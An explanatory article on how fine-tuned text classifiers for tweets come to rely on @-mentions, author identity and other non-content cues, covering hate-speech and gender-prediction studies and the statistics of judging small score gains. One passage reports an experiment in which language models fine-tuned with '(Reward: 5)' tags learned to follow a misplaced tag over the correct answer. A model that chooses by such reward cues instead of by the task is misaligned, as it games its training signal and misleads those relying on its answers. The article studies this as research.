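# Spurious Cues in Social-Media Text Classifiers: @-Mentions and Other Non-Content Tokens

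## What counts as a spurious cue in a social-media post?

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing a label from a fixed list, such as abusive or harmless, positive or negative, or written by a woman or by a man. Developers often build one for social-media posts by taking a language model already trained on a large amount of text and training it a little further on labelled posts. The classifier can score well by relying on spurious cues, which are features of the text that predict the label in the collected data but would not predict it in the intended task. On Twitter (now X), account names, retweet markers and links can all be spurious cues.

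Take an invented post:

> RT @johanson: worst refereeing I have seen all year 😡 #CupFinal news.example/k7

The seven plain words state the complaint, and most readers could tell from the angry face alone that the post is negative. The hashtag identifies the match and connects the post to every other post with the same tag. "RT" stands for retweet, which means that whoever posted this is passing on somebody else's words. "@johanson" is an @-mention, or handle, which consists of the @ sign followed by an account name. Here it identifies the complaint's author, but in other posts it addresses somebody ("@johanson did you see that?"). The link consists mostly of arbitrary characters and leads to a page that the reader can't see from here.

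A token is a unit of text that the model reads, which may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. The tokens in the retweet marker, the handle and the link are non-content tokens because they belong to the platform's format or the post's origin more than to what the post says. The emoji is content, and the hashtag is somewhere in between. Which tokens count as content depends on the task. "RT" is irrelevant to whether the post is negative, but it matters a good deal for guessing the account holder's gender, because it indicates that someone else wrote the words.

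### Training and scoring a classifier

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned from English text by predicting words that had been blanked out. It turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that summarises it. To make a classifier, one adds a small "classification head" that converts this vector into a score for each label (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*). Fine-tuning then trains the whole model further on labelled examples of one task, adjusting it in small steps to reduce its errors. *BERTweet* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020) uses a typical procedure for tweets, with up to 30 passes over the training data, stopping early if five passes in a row bring no improvement on a held-out portion, and five repeats with different random seeds. Such a procedure doesn't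 separate tokens that are part of a post's message from those that aren't. Any token that helps to reduce the errors can gain influence, and the way people collect posts can easily make a handle one of those tokens.

Scoring means running the classifier on labelled posts that played no part in training, and counting. Say a classifier looks for abuse in 1,000 posts, 100 of them abusive:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
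| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

- Accuracy is the share of all posts that it gets right: (80 + 855) / 1,000 = 93.5%. A classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90% here, so accuracy means little when one label is rare.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are abusive: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- Recall is the share of abusive posts that it flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
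- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 71%. Where neither label is the "positive" one, as with gender, researchers often compute an F1 for each label and average the two (macro-F1, about 84% here).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.

These figures all cover the whole test set, so they can hide a cue completely. Suppose 150 of the 900 harmless posts contain an @-mention, and all 45 false alarms are among those 150. The false positive rate is then 30% for posts with a mention and zero for the others, but the overall rate is still 5%.

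### What the model reads in a handle

A tokenizer splits a post into words or word segments, and each one enters the model as a separate vector (Song and Zhou, 2021, *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System*). BERT's tokenizer makes every punctuation character its own token (Apache OpenNLP, *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*) and breaks words that are missing from its vocabulary into pieces that are in it. The lower-case version of BERT therefore receives "@johanson" as three tokens: "@", "johan" and "##son", where the ## marks a piece that continues a word.

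The model processes the handle as several fragments, including "Johan", which presumably appears often enough in ordinary text for BERT to represent it as a man's first name. A gender classifier can use that fragment even for accounts that never appeared in its training data. One handle therefore offers at least three possible cues: the bare @ (this post mentions somebody), the name fragments (somebody with this sort of name) and the full sequence (this particular account). In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) include the bare "@" among the previously unreported suspect tokens they found in a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech.

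A placeholder is a generic token that replaces every real handle or link. Nguyen and colleagues trained BERTweet on 850 million English tweets in which they replaced every handle with @USER, replaced every link with HTTPURL, and spelled out emoji as words. *TurkishBERTweet* (2023) does much the same for Turkish, hiding handles for privacy, but keeps the name of each linked site.

After replacement, the invented post begins "RT @USER: worst refereeing", so no model could distinguish @johanson from @maria_lopez. The placeholders still show that the post contains mentions, how many there are, and where they appear. If abusive posts in the collected data mention people more often than harmless ones do, the placeholder still predicts abuse. Similarly, a link that keeps its site name still shows where a story came from, which a fake-news classifier could use instead of the story's content.

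### Defining a spurious cue

Pezeshkpour and colleagues offer a definition that fits all these cases. Let f(x) be 1 if post x has some feature, for instance "contains @johanson", and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be the distribution from which the collected posts come, and D* the distribution of the task that one would actually like to solve. The feature is spurious if it correlates with the label y in D but not in D*:

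P_D(y | f(x) = 1) ≠ P_D(y), while P_D*(y | f(x) = 1) = P_D*(y).

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) quantifies this with a toy model of positive and negative sentences about pizza or sushi. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each occur with probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each occur with probability (1 − α)/4, so P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.4 in the collected data, a pizza sentence has a 70% chance of being positive. If α is 0 in D*, the chance is 50%, and the word "pizza" gives no information about the label. With a different crowd of reviewers, α might be −0.4, and a classifier that labels every pizza sentence positive would be wrong on 70% of them.

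Nobody has a sample of D*. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining expert annotators who carefully label posts from wherever the classifier will run, which at least requires researchers to say where that is. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that authors who object to a correlation because it fails to generalize rarely specify what it should generalize to, and that no correlation holds in every possible distribution. If a classifier is trained on posts by one football club's fans and meant for the same fans next week, @johanson may well still predict the label, and under that choice of D* it isn't spurious.

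### Swapping the handle

Another test, which doesn't need a sample from D*, is to change only the suspect token and ask whether the right label would change. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses this test to separate words like "Spielberg" from words like "wonderful" in film reviews. Reviews that name Steven Spielberg tend to be positive, but replacing his name with another director's doesn't make a sentence any less positive. In the invented tweet, the refereeing is still the worst of the year if @maria_lopez replaces @johanson. The right sentiment label therefore stays the same, and a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake.

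People mostly agree on which words are spurious. The two annotators who sorted words into spurious and genuine for Wang and Culotta agreed 96% of the time, and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations, which are common in tweets.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) turns the swap test into a quantity called the probability of necessity, which is how likely the label is to change if one replaces the feature in a text that has both. The paper pairs it with the probability of sufficiency, which is how likely the label is to appear if one adds the feature to a text that has neither. A director's name scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, since removing it often changes the right answer but its presence alone doesn't determine the answer. A model should use "not", but it goes wrong if it predicts "negative"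 whenever the word appears. The swap test can't catch that error, because the prediction should change when "not" is replaced. The test works for irrelevant tokens, which handles usually are in sentiment tasks. But "He's turning into @johanson" means something different for each account one might insert, so the probability of necessity has to be an average over many contexts.

The test fails differently for gender prediction, where the label describes the author and no edit to a tweet changes who wrote it. Replacing a handle, or replacing "my husband" with "my wife", leaves the correct label unchanged, so by this test every word is irrelevant. The test fails because the label here causes the text. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) distinguish such tasks from those in which the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether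 a review is helpful, and they show that the two kinds need different remedies. For tasks in which the label causes the text, Eisenstein asks whether a given part of the text would have been different if the label had been. Women and men may differ in whom they mention, so the answer for handles could be yes, but whether a mention is ever a fair signal is disputed.

### Four claims about one token

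The remark "this classifier relies on mentions" can mean any of four things:

1. Mentions correlate with the label in the collected data.
2. The trained model uses mentions when it makes predictions.
3. It ought not to use them.
4. Its use of them makes it perform worse once deployed.

Papers apply the word "spurious" to different items on this list. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses it for any attribute that shifts the probability of a label in the training data. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, calls a correlated feature spurious only when the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. It is safer to keep "spurious cue" for the D and D* definition and to call a trained model's reliance on such a cue a "shortcut".

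Counting can show that a cue correlates with a label, but showing that a particular trained model uses the cue requires changing the model's input. Ravuru and Srivastava compared correlation with use in models that decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. They found ten surface patterns that reliably predicted a label in the training data, rewrote examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the model's probability for the associated label fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, which has a similar design but different pretraining, depended on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but neither model used it.

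The same procedure found predictive words in two sets of film reviews. It could test five of them in one set and eight in the other, and it detected no dependence on any of them. This does not show that BERT ignores words of praise.

The rewrites had to preserve the review's meaning, so another word of praise presumably replaced the one removed. The result comes from a single model with a single random seed.

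Results are similar for stop words such as "the" and "of". Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, trained BERT on only the shuffled stop words of film reviews, and it labelled 69% of new reviews correctly, against 50% by chance. A classifier can therefore learn the correlation between stop words and labels, but a BERT model trained on the full reviews showed only a mild stop-word bias.

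Whether a classifier's use of a cue is unwarranted is a judgement, and researchers base it on different grounds. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject. Some papers gave more than one reason for calling a correlation spurious: 126 said it fails to generalize, 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, 80 that it does social or ethical harm, and 53 that a human wouldn't use it. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. These grounds can conflict when the cue is a handle. A person guessing a stranger's gender on Twitter might well look at whom the stranger talks to, so a classifier that does the same is human-like, but it may still fail on tweets from a later year.

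Harm to performance has to be shown separately, because a shortcut often does no harm on in-distribution test data, meaning data from the same source as the training data. Wang and Culotta explain that the same correlation is present in both, so the cue still works. The harm appears on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source, or when the world changes, for example when Spielberg makes a bad film. It can also appear within the original test set, in posts where the cue suggests the wrong label. Wang and Culotta score such sentences separately, for example negative reviews that name Spielberg. For a handle associated with abuse in the training data, the posts to check are the harmless ones that contain it.

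## How does a fine-tuned model come to rely on an @-mention?

A model's reliance on a handle starts with how the training posts are collected. Hate speech and rumours are rare, so researchers search for keywords that tend to accompany them, or take many posts from a few accounts. Some handles then occur mostly in posts with one label, and the model can reduce its errors during fine-tuning by using those handles to predict the label.

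### Collecting the posts

Researchers have scrutinized one corpus closely, a set of 16,907 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, labeled as racist, sexist or neither. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, describe how the tweets were collected. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for slurs and for terms often used in attacks on minorities, then identified further terms and a small number of prolific users from the results.

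Collecting tweets by keyword can be enough to link a handle to a label. For one dataset of tweets labelled for sexism, the search terms included "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest whose female contestants attract sexist remarks. About 13.6% of the tweets labelled sexist contain the show's name as a hashtag or a handle. Rumour datasets have a similar problem with the keywords of particular news events.

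The prolific users skew the corpus far more. When Klubička and Fernández downloaded it in May 2017, 5,068 hateful tweets were still available. One user had written 1,927 tweets labelled racist, and two others had written 1,320 and 964 labelled sexist, so three people account for 83% of the hateful tweets. Any account that one of them often mentioned will seem to be associated with hate. The link between writer and label is complete in gender data drawn from celebrities' accounts, where all of a person's tweets have the same label.

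The labelling rules added to the effect. An ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic counted as hateful if it contained an offensive screen name, so the handle sometimes helped decide the label. A tweet that quoted a hateful one after "RT" also counted as hateful, even if the person quoting it objected. About 30% of the hateful tweets contain "RT". These quotations normally include the quoted account's handle, so people who argued with a prolific author presumably put that author's handle into more tweets labelled hateful.

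Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple model of how collection creates such a correlation. Imagine a pool of posts in which a handle occurs equally often with label A and label B. Whenever the collector draws a B post with the handle, he or she discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the collected posts that contain the handle, the share labelled A is then

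1 / (2 − r).

The share is one half when r = 0 and 90% when r = 8/9. A search that misses most of the harmless posts with a given handle has the same result as discarding them on purpose.

Collecting more posts in the same way doesn't help. The expected share stays at 1/(2 − r), and a larger sample only estimates it more precisely. Gardner and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. If a token occurs in n posts and a share p of them have label A, then

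z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

measures how far the token is from being neutral. A handle with 90 of its 100 posts in A has a z of 8, which chance practically never produces. A handle with 55% of its posts in A has a z of only 1 if it occurs in 100 posts, but a z of 10 if it occurs in 10,000. Bigger corpora therefore contain more tokens with a detectable lean towards one label.

### What training rewards

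Suppose A and B are equally common and a handle appears in 100 training tweets, 90 in A and 10 in B. The handle is then nine times as frequent in A as in B, so it contributes odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A. Suppose also that tokens are independent given the class, so that within each class, the other words are distributed the same way whether or not the handle is present. We can then multiply the odds from different tokens.

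If a new tweet contains the handle but its other words favour B by 4 to 1, the combined odds are 9 × 1/4, or 9 to 4 in favour of A, so the probability of A is 9/13, about 0.69. Without the handle it would be 1/5, so the handle alone changes the model's answer from B to A.

In fine-tuning, BERT learns by reducing a loss rather than by counting tokens like this. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that has learned nothing and gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every post. If it learns only to give A a probability of 0.9 when the handle appears, this one easily recognised feature cuts its average loss on those 100 tweets by more than half, to 0.33.

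The mechanism is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simpler classifier with one weight per token. Each training step changes the handle's weight in proportion to a sum over the tweets that contain it. A tweet in A adds 1 minus the predicted probability of A, and a tweet in B subtracts that probability. With 90 tweets in A, 10 in B and every prediction starting at 0.5, the sum is 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40, so the weight goes up. It stops rising when the average predicted probability of A over the 100 tweets reaches 0.9. If the other words already bring the average to 0.9, the sum is zero and the handle's weight doesn't change. A handle therefore gains influence when predictions from the rest of the text underestimate how often one label occurs among the tweets that contain it. BERT has no single weight for a handle, but the same prediction errors drive its training.

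Frequency matters because a handle in 100 tweets contributes 100 terms to that sum on every pass through the data, and a handle in two tweets contributes two. Ease of learning matters too, and a handle is easy to learn because it reaches the model as the same fragments in the same order each time, whereas people can express contempt in many ways, often indirectly. Pretraining seems to reduce this advantage. Liusie and colleagues found that BERT showed only a mild bias towards the stop words in film reviews, while a network of the same design trained from scratch learned a stronger bias and still showed it on tweets. One explanation is that a pretrained model can already represent the meaning of a sentence fairly well, which leaves less error for a cue to remove.

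The assumption of independence usually fails for real authors. Somebody who mentions @johanson in every tweet probably also repeats certain phrases, so the handle and the phrases are largely the same evidence, and multiplying their odds counts that evidence twice. A trained model can correct for this by dividing the credit between them, but if they always occur together, it can't learn from the labels to prefer the phrases over the handle.

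A model can learn to rely on such a cue even when every training label is correct. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested this on much larger models. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always stood next to the right option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. When they moved the high tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time, compared with 12 to 16% for models trained on the same task without tags. A nonsense word, "Florp", worked as well as "Reward". The models trained with tags still answered 72 to 78% of the questions correctly when there were no tags, so they followed the tag even though they could do the task.

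Models relied on the tag much more when it had been more reliable in training. On a set of science questions, one of the models followed a misplaced tag 95% of the time if the tag had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if it had been right in half of the training questions. A handle with a 90% association falls between these cases, and models differed in how reliable the tag had to be before they depended on it strongly. The cue doesn't have to be common in the corpus. Even when only 1 to 10% of the training questions had tags, accuracy on questions with a misplaced tag fell as that share grew.

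The tag is only loosely comparable to a handle, since it pointed directly at an answer and a handle only makes one label more likely. But the experiment shows, under controlled conditions, that a model can learn a shortcut even when the labels are correct.

### Author identity as the hidden variable

In a corpus like Waseem and Hovy's, a tweet's author is a confounder, a common cause of both the handles in the tweet and its label. Someone who writes almost nothing but sexist tweets also addresses certain accounts repeatedly, so those accounts' handles correlate with the sexism label even if their owners have done nothing sexist.

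Mentions can help a program identify which candidate on a list wrote a tweet. *Writer Identification Using Microblogging Texts for Social Media Forensics* (2020) found that adding Twitter-specific features (mentions, links, hashtags and quotations) to any other measure of style improved the results. With more than 500 tweets per user and a few hundred candidates, the program ranked the right author first 97 to 99% of the time using some features. Accuracy declined as the time between the training and test tweets grew, so some of the patterns that identify a user don't last.

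The usual way of testing a classifier hides all this. Researchers commonly split the tweets at random, say 80% for training and 20% for testing, regardless of who wrote them. If an author has k tweets in the corpus and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one other is in the training set is about 1 − 0.2^(k − 1), which is already 96% for three tweets. A model that has learned to recognise authors can therefore use that ability on nearly every test tweet by an author with three or more tweets in the corpus.

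In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) calculated how well a classifier could score by recognising users alone. In their copy of the corpus, one user wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and another wrote 96% of the racist ones. A program that labelled every tweet by the first user sexist, every tweet by the second racist, and all other tweets harmless would reach an F1 of 87%.

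They then re-examined two published classifiers, both built on recurrent networks, an older design than BERT. Each had scored a macro-F1 of 93 to 94% on this corpus, but information from the test tweets had leaked into training. Fixing the leaks lowered the scores to 73% and 80%. Next they tested the classifiers only on whether a tweet was hateful, using an author-disjoint split, in which no author has tweets in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 was 44% for one classifier and 35% for the other, and the classifiers detected only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets, respectively.

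Recognising authors explains at most part of the difference between 73% and 44%. The earlier scores are for three labels and the later ones for two. Arango and colleagues also kept at least 85% of each class's tweets in the training set, which forced both of the most prolific users into it. The classifiers therefore learned about hate largely from two people and had to find it in other people's tweets. Some of the drop must come from how little those two users' tweets have in common with everyone else's.

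Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, made a cleaner comparison by testing one of the same classifiers on both kinds of split with the same labels. By then nearly all the racist tweets had disappeared from Twitter, so the task was to separate sexist tweets from those labelled neither racist nor sexist. They also tested a corpus by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, from which they could retrieve 1,118 hateful tweets by 566 users, or about two per user.

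| Corpus | Score | Random split | Author-disjoint split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | F1, sexist | 70.7 | 37.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | macro-F1 | 80.3 | 61.1 |
| Davidson and colleagues | F1, hateful | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Davidson and colleagues | macro-F1 | 69.9 | 68.8 |

Keeping the authors in the training and test sets separate lowered performance sharply on datasets where a few people wrote most of the hateful posts, and barely changed it on the others, as one would expect if the classifiers were relying on author identity.

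Changing whose tweets are in the training data also changes the result. Arango and colleagues capped each user of the Waseem and Hovy corpus at 250 tweets per class and added the hateful tweets from the Davidson corpus. The new training set was half the size of the original, but on a third corpus the F1 for hateful tweets rose from 21% to 53% for one classifier and from 22% to 62% for the other. The added tweets brought new vocabulary as well as new authors, so the gain can't all be due to the cap.

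Chaudhry and Lease argue that a classifier should take the author into account, because people who post hate speech often do so again and a platform with their full history should not disregard it. They object to letting a model pick up author information haphazardly, from whichever users happen to have tweets in the training set. They gave the classifier each author's 20 most recent tweets as an explicit input. F1 for sexist tweets rose from 70.7% to 81.9% with a random split, but only from 37.8% to 40.8% with an author-disjoint one. Since all of an author's tweets came with the same 20 tweets attached, the larger gain is probably due in part to the classifier again identifying authors.

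Researchers often can't check for this, because public corpora tend to leave out user names. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of a 2019 hate-speech competition which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined, citing privacy law and saying that hate-speech detection should be about language and not users. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether a model trained on those tweets has learned to detect hateful language or to recognise particular users.

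An author-disjoint split removes every clue to a known author at once, including favourite topics, turns of phrase and handles. The drops in the table therefore don't measure how much the models relied on @-mentions to recognise authors.

### What a hate-speech model encodes about authors

Fine-tuned BERT models also do worse when tested on a different hate-speech corpus from the one they were trained on. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, report losses of 2 to 30 points of macro-F1 in such tests. These losses do not show what the models had learned from the training corpus.

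Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, looked for author identity inside fine-tuned hate-speech classifiers. They fine-tuned three BERT models to separate hateful from harmless posts, one on the Waseem and Hovy tweets they could still retrieve and one on posts from each of two selections of Reddit authors. For the Twitter model, they focused on the ten most frequent authors, who had written 6,792 tweets, 30% of them hateful. The model reached an F1 of 91% on the fifth of these tweets that they held out for testing.

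Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal representation as input, to predict who wrote a tweet. They gave it the vector of 768 numbers that the hate-speech model uses to classify the tweet. If the probe succeeds on held-out tweets, the vector contains information about who wrote them. For comparison, they ran the same probe on BERT without fine-tuning.

| Data | Guessing the most frequent author | Probe on untuned BERT | Probe on hate-speech model | Variance in predictions due to author |
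| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, 10 authors | 53.1% | 83.96% | 88.24% | 0.61 |
| Reddit, 25 authors | 8.2% | 40.69% | 39.83% | 0.22 |
| Reddit, 50 authors | 4.5% | 25.35% | 21.73% | 0.22 |

Most of the author information was already in BERT before fine-tuning. Untuned BERT summarises a text's subject and style, which makes it fairly easy to tell apart ten people with different preoccupations. Fine-tuning for hate speech raised the probe's accuracy at identifying authors by about four points on Twitter. On Reddit, fine-tuning didn't raise the probe's accuracy, and lowered it when there were 50 authors.

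The last column comes closer to measuring how much the model uses information about the author. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that on Twitter, 61% of the variation in the model's predicted probability of hate across test posts was between authors rather than between posts by the same author. The false positive rate also varied widely. It averaged 16% across the ten authors, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so the model wrongly flagged some people's harmless tweets far more often than others'. The rates for individual authors are rough, since the least frequent author had only 25 tweets in all.

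Author and label are correlated in these data, so some entanglement is unavoidable. Suppose a corpus had two authors, one always hateful and one always harmless. A perfect classifier that judged every tweet only by its words would still give each author a constant score, so all the variance would lie between authors and a probe could identify the author every time. The 0.61 would need to be compared with the same calculation for the true labels, and only an excess over that figure would suggest that the model uses identity beyond what the labels explain. The four-point gain on Twitter is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that gets better at separating hateful from harmless tweets also gets better at separating their authors.

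The study doesn't isolate mentions either, but it did test several tools for removing personal details. After one tool replaced the details it detected with placeholders and the team retrained the model, the probe still identified the Twitter author 83.5% of the time, and the hate-speech F1 fell from 91.0% to 87.6%. Evidently, much of what identifies these authors remains after obvious identifiers are removed. Measuring how much of that remainder lies in handles would take a separate experiment that changes only the handles.

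### Is every correlated token suspect?

Gardner and colleagues use their account of biased collection to argue that, in any task that requires understanding language, all correlations between a single token and a label are spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews. A competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can follow a negation or be sarcastic. In data suited to testing comprehension, each label would be equally likely given any one word, and only combinations of words would be informative. Gardner and colleagues grant that a developer who only wants accurate labels has good reason to exploit "amazing", but they argue that a high score obtained this way is weak evidence of comprehension.

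Gardner and colleagues also found that models learn small correlations. They fed single words to a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical tie to it against the 50 with the weakest. The strongly tied words raised the label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. Many were ordinary words such as "for" and "there", which correlate only weakly with one label but occur very often. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect may be different in full sentences.

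Eisenstein replies that this criterion treats different kinds of correlation alike. In an extended version of the pizza-and-sushi model, each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated and an adjective. For no word to be informative, pizza and sushi would have to be equally popular, half of the positive sentences would have to be like "isn't disappointing", and half of the negative ones like "isn't delicious". Hardly any real dataset could meet these conditions, and a richer grammar would add more. Since nearly every word fails the criterion, it can't pick out the harmful ones.

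The test can also miss words that matter. In the perfectly balanced data, "delicious" would be equally common in positive and negative sentences, but replacing it with "disappointing" would still reverse the correct label.

Eisenstein therefore recommends focusing on correlated tokens that one can swap without changing the correct label, such as most handles in sentiment data. A handle's correlation with a label is also likely to be less stable than that of "amazing", because how often people mention an account, and in what mood, can change with the next sample of users, while the meaning of "amazing" changes much less. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge of the task, because counts of tokens and labels don't show which tokens should affect the label.

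## What did removing mentions do to a BERT gender classifier?

In *Analyzing Gender Polarity in Short Social Media Texts with BERT*, Yousefian Jazi, Mirzaeinia and Yousefian Jazi (2024) came to @-mentions by reading a trained model's mistakes, whereas the hate-speech studies began with how the tweets had been collected. The researchers wanted to know whether a single tweet reveals if its author is a man or a woman. One motive was security, because a tweet that doesn't fit the account holder's style could be a warning sign of a takeover like the 2020 hack of about 130 prominent Twitter accounts.

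The study drew on a public collection of tweets by the 1,000 most followed celebrities. It used 37 English-speaking accounts, 21 belonging to women and 16 to men, so that each gender supplied about half of the tweets. Twenty-two of the 37 are singers. Five of the six actors are women and both of the sports figures are men, so a handle that indicates someone's profession could also be a clue to their gender.

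They removed retweets, which cut the number of tweets considerably. The collection stored each emoji as a string of byte codes, and they replaced 842 of these codes with names, so \xF0\x9F\x98\xA0 became "ANGRY FACE". Then they shuffled the tweets, set aside 25% for validation, and checked that both parts resembled the whole in gender balance and tweet length.

The model was the lower-case version of BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. A dropout layer on top switched off random parts of the vector during training, and a single output gave the probability of one gender. Each model trained for 10 passes over the data at 25 minutes a pass, a little over four hours in total.

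While reviewing mislabelled tweets, the researchers got the impression that mentioning another account changed the model's prediction. They also noticed other patterns, such as that women's tweets misclassified as men's were shorter than those classified correctly. They followed up on the mentions by deleting them from the data and repeating the fine-tuning and validation, once with emoji names and once without. The F1 column below is calculated from their precision and recall figures.

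| Mentions | Emojis as words | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | No | 0.7764 | 0.7841 | 0.7728 | 0.7784 |
| Kept | Yes | 0.7807 | 0.7571 | 0.8370 | 0.7950 |
| Deleted | No | 0.7813 | 0.7600 | 0.7904 | 0.7749 |
| Deleted | Yes | 0.7901 | 0.7663 | 0.8001 | 0.7828 |

Removing mentions raised accuracy by 0.49 points without the emoji names and by 0.94 points with them, which the authors took as confirmation that mentions affect the model's performance. With emoji names, recall fell from 0.8370 to 0.8001 and precision rose slightly. Without them, recall rose and precision fell. F1 fell in both conditions, by 0.35 and 1.2 points, so by that measure removing mentions made the classifier worse.

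### Could the gain be chance?

The paper's text doesn't state how many tweets the validation set contained, and it mentions neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals. No account had more than about 4,000 tweets, so the 37 accounts had at most about 148,000, and the validation set, a quarter of the total, had at most about 37,000. The tweets probably come from the collection described in Ecosyste.ms' *Twitter Celebrity Matcher*, which also stores tweets as byte strings. That collection holds about 2.5 million tweets from 915 accounts. At that average, the validation set would have had about 25,000 tweets before retweets were removed, so 10,000 is a reasonable working guess.

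The standard error of a score is the typical size of the error that comes from having tested on one sample of tweets and not another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n independent items. For the difference between two accuracies from separate test sets, one adds the two squared errors and takes the root. With emoji names and n = 10,000, that is

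√(0.7807 × 0.2193 / 10,000 + 0.7901 × 0.2099 / 10,000) = 0.0058,

or about 0.6 points. Other sizes give the following:

| Assumed validation tweets | Standard error of the difference | Gain of 0.49 points, in standard errors | Gain of 0.94 points, in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 25,000 | 0.4 points | 1.3 | 2.6 |
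| 37,000 | 0.3 points | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The usual threshold for a z-score is 1.96. A z-score of 1 is very weak evidence by the standard in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), since chance alone produces a larger one, in either direction, 32% of the time. The bigger gain would pass the threshold with about 14,700 tweets. The smaller one would need 55,000, more than these accounts could have provided. That both gains are positive is slight evidence of an effect, since two independent results would both be positive by chance a quarter of the time.

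These figures are calculated as if every tweet were independent, but tweets by the same person aren't. If deleting mentions helps with some accounts and hurts with others, the gains on one account's tweets will be correlated. Miller gives a correction for such clusters and finds that it can triple the standard error on a reading-comprehension test. With 10,000 tweets spread evenly over 37 accounts, a correlation of only 0.01 nearly doubles the standard error. The corrected error is the relevant one if the claim is about celebrities in general and not just these 37.

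A paired test could have been more sensitive. It runs both models on the same tweets and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call McNemar's test the standard choice for comparing classifiers this way. If b is the number of tweets that only the new model gets right and c the number that only the old one does, the statistic is

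χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and it has to exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. With 10,000 tweets, a gain of 0.94 points means b − c = 94. The test would then be significant if the two models differed in correctness on fewer than about 2,300 tweets. The gain of 0.49 points would need them to differ on fewer than 625.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) cites earlier findings that two separately trained networks disagree on roughly as many test items as each one gets wrong. Here that would mean disagreement on 22% of the tweets, or 2,200. The larger gain would then be barely significant (χ² = 4.0), and the smaller one would not be significant (χ² = 1.1). Deleting the mentions also changes the input, which might increase the disagreement.

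*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest true effect that McNemar's test detects 80% of the time as about 2.8 × √(d/n), where n is the number of items and d is the share of them on which exactly one model is right. With d = 0.22 and 10,000 tweets, this is 1.3 points. Both reported gains are smaller, so an experiment of this size would often miss such effects even if they were real.

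The paired test also needs each model's answer to every tweet, matched by tweet. Overall scores aren't enough.

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data gives different scores too, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the added layer depend on a random seed. Jordan shows that for classifiers with two labels, if runs differ little in underlying quality, the variance between them on a fixed test set is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. For 22% errors and 10,000 tweets, the standard deviation is 0.33 points for one run and 0.47 points for the difference between two. Two runs that differ only in their seed would often differ by as much as the smaller gain. This variation overlaps with what McNemar's test allows for, so one shouldn't add the two.

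Measured variation can be larger. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases and found a standard deviation of 0.80 points in the error rate, on a much smaller test set. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Two runs gave the same answer to 98% of the items in a sentiment task but to only 68% in a small test of causal reasoning.

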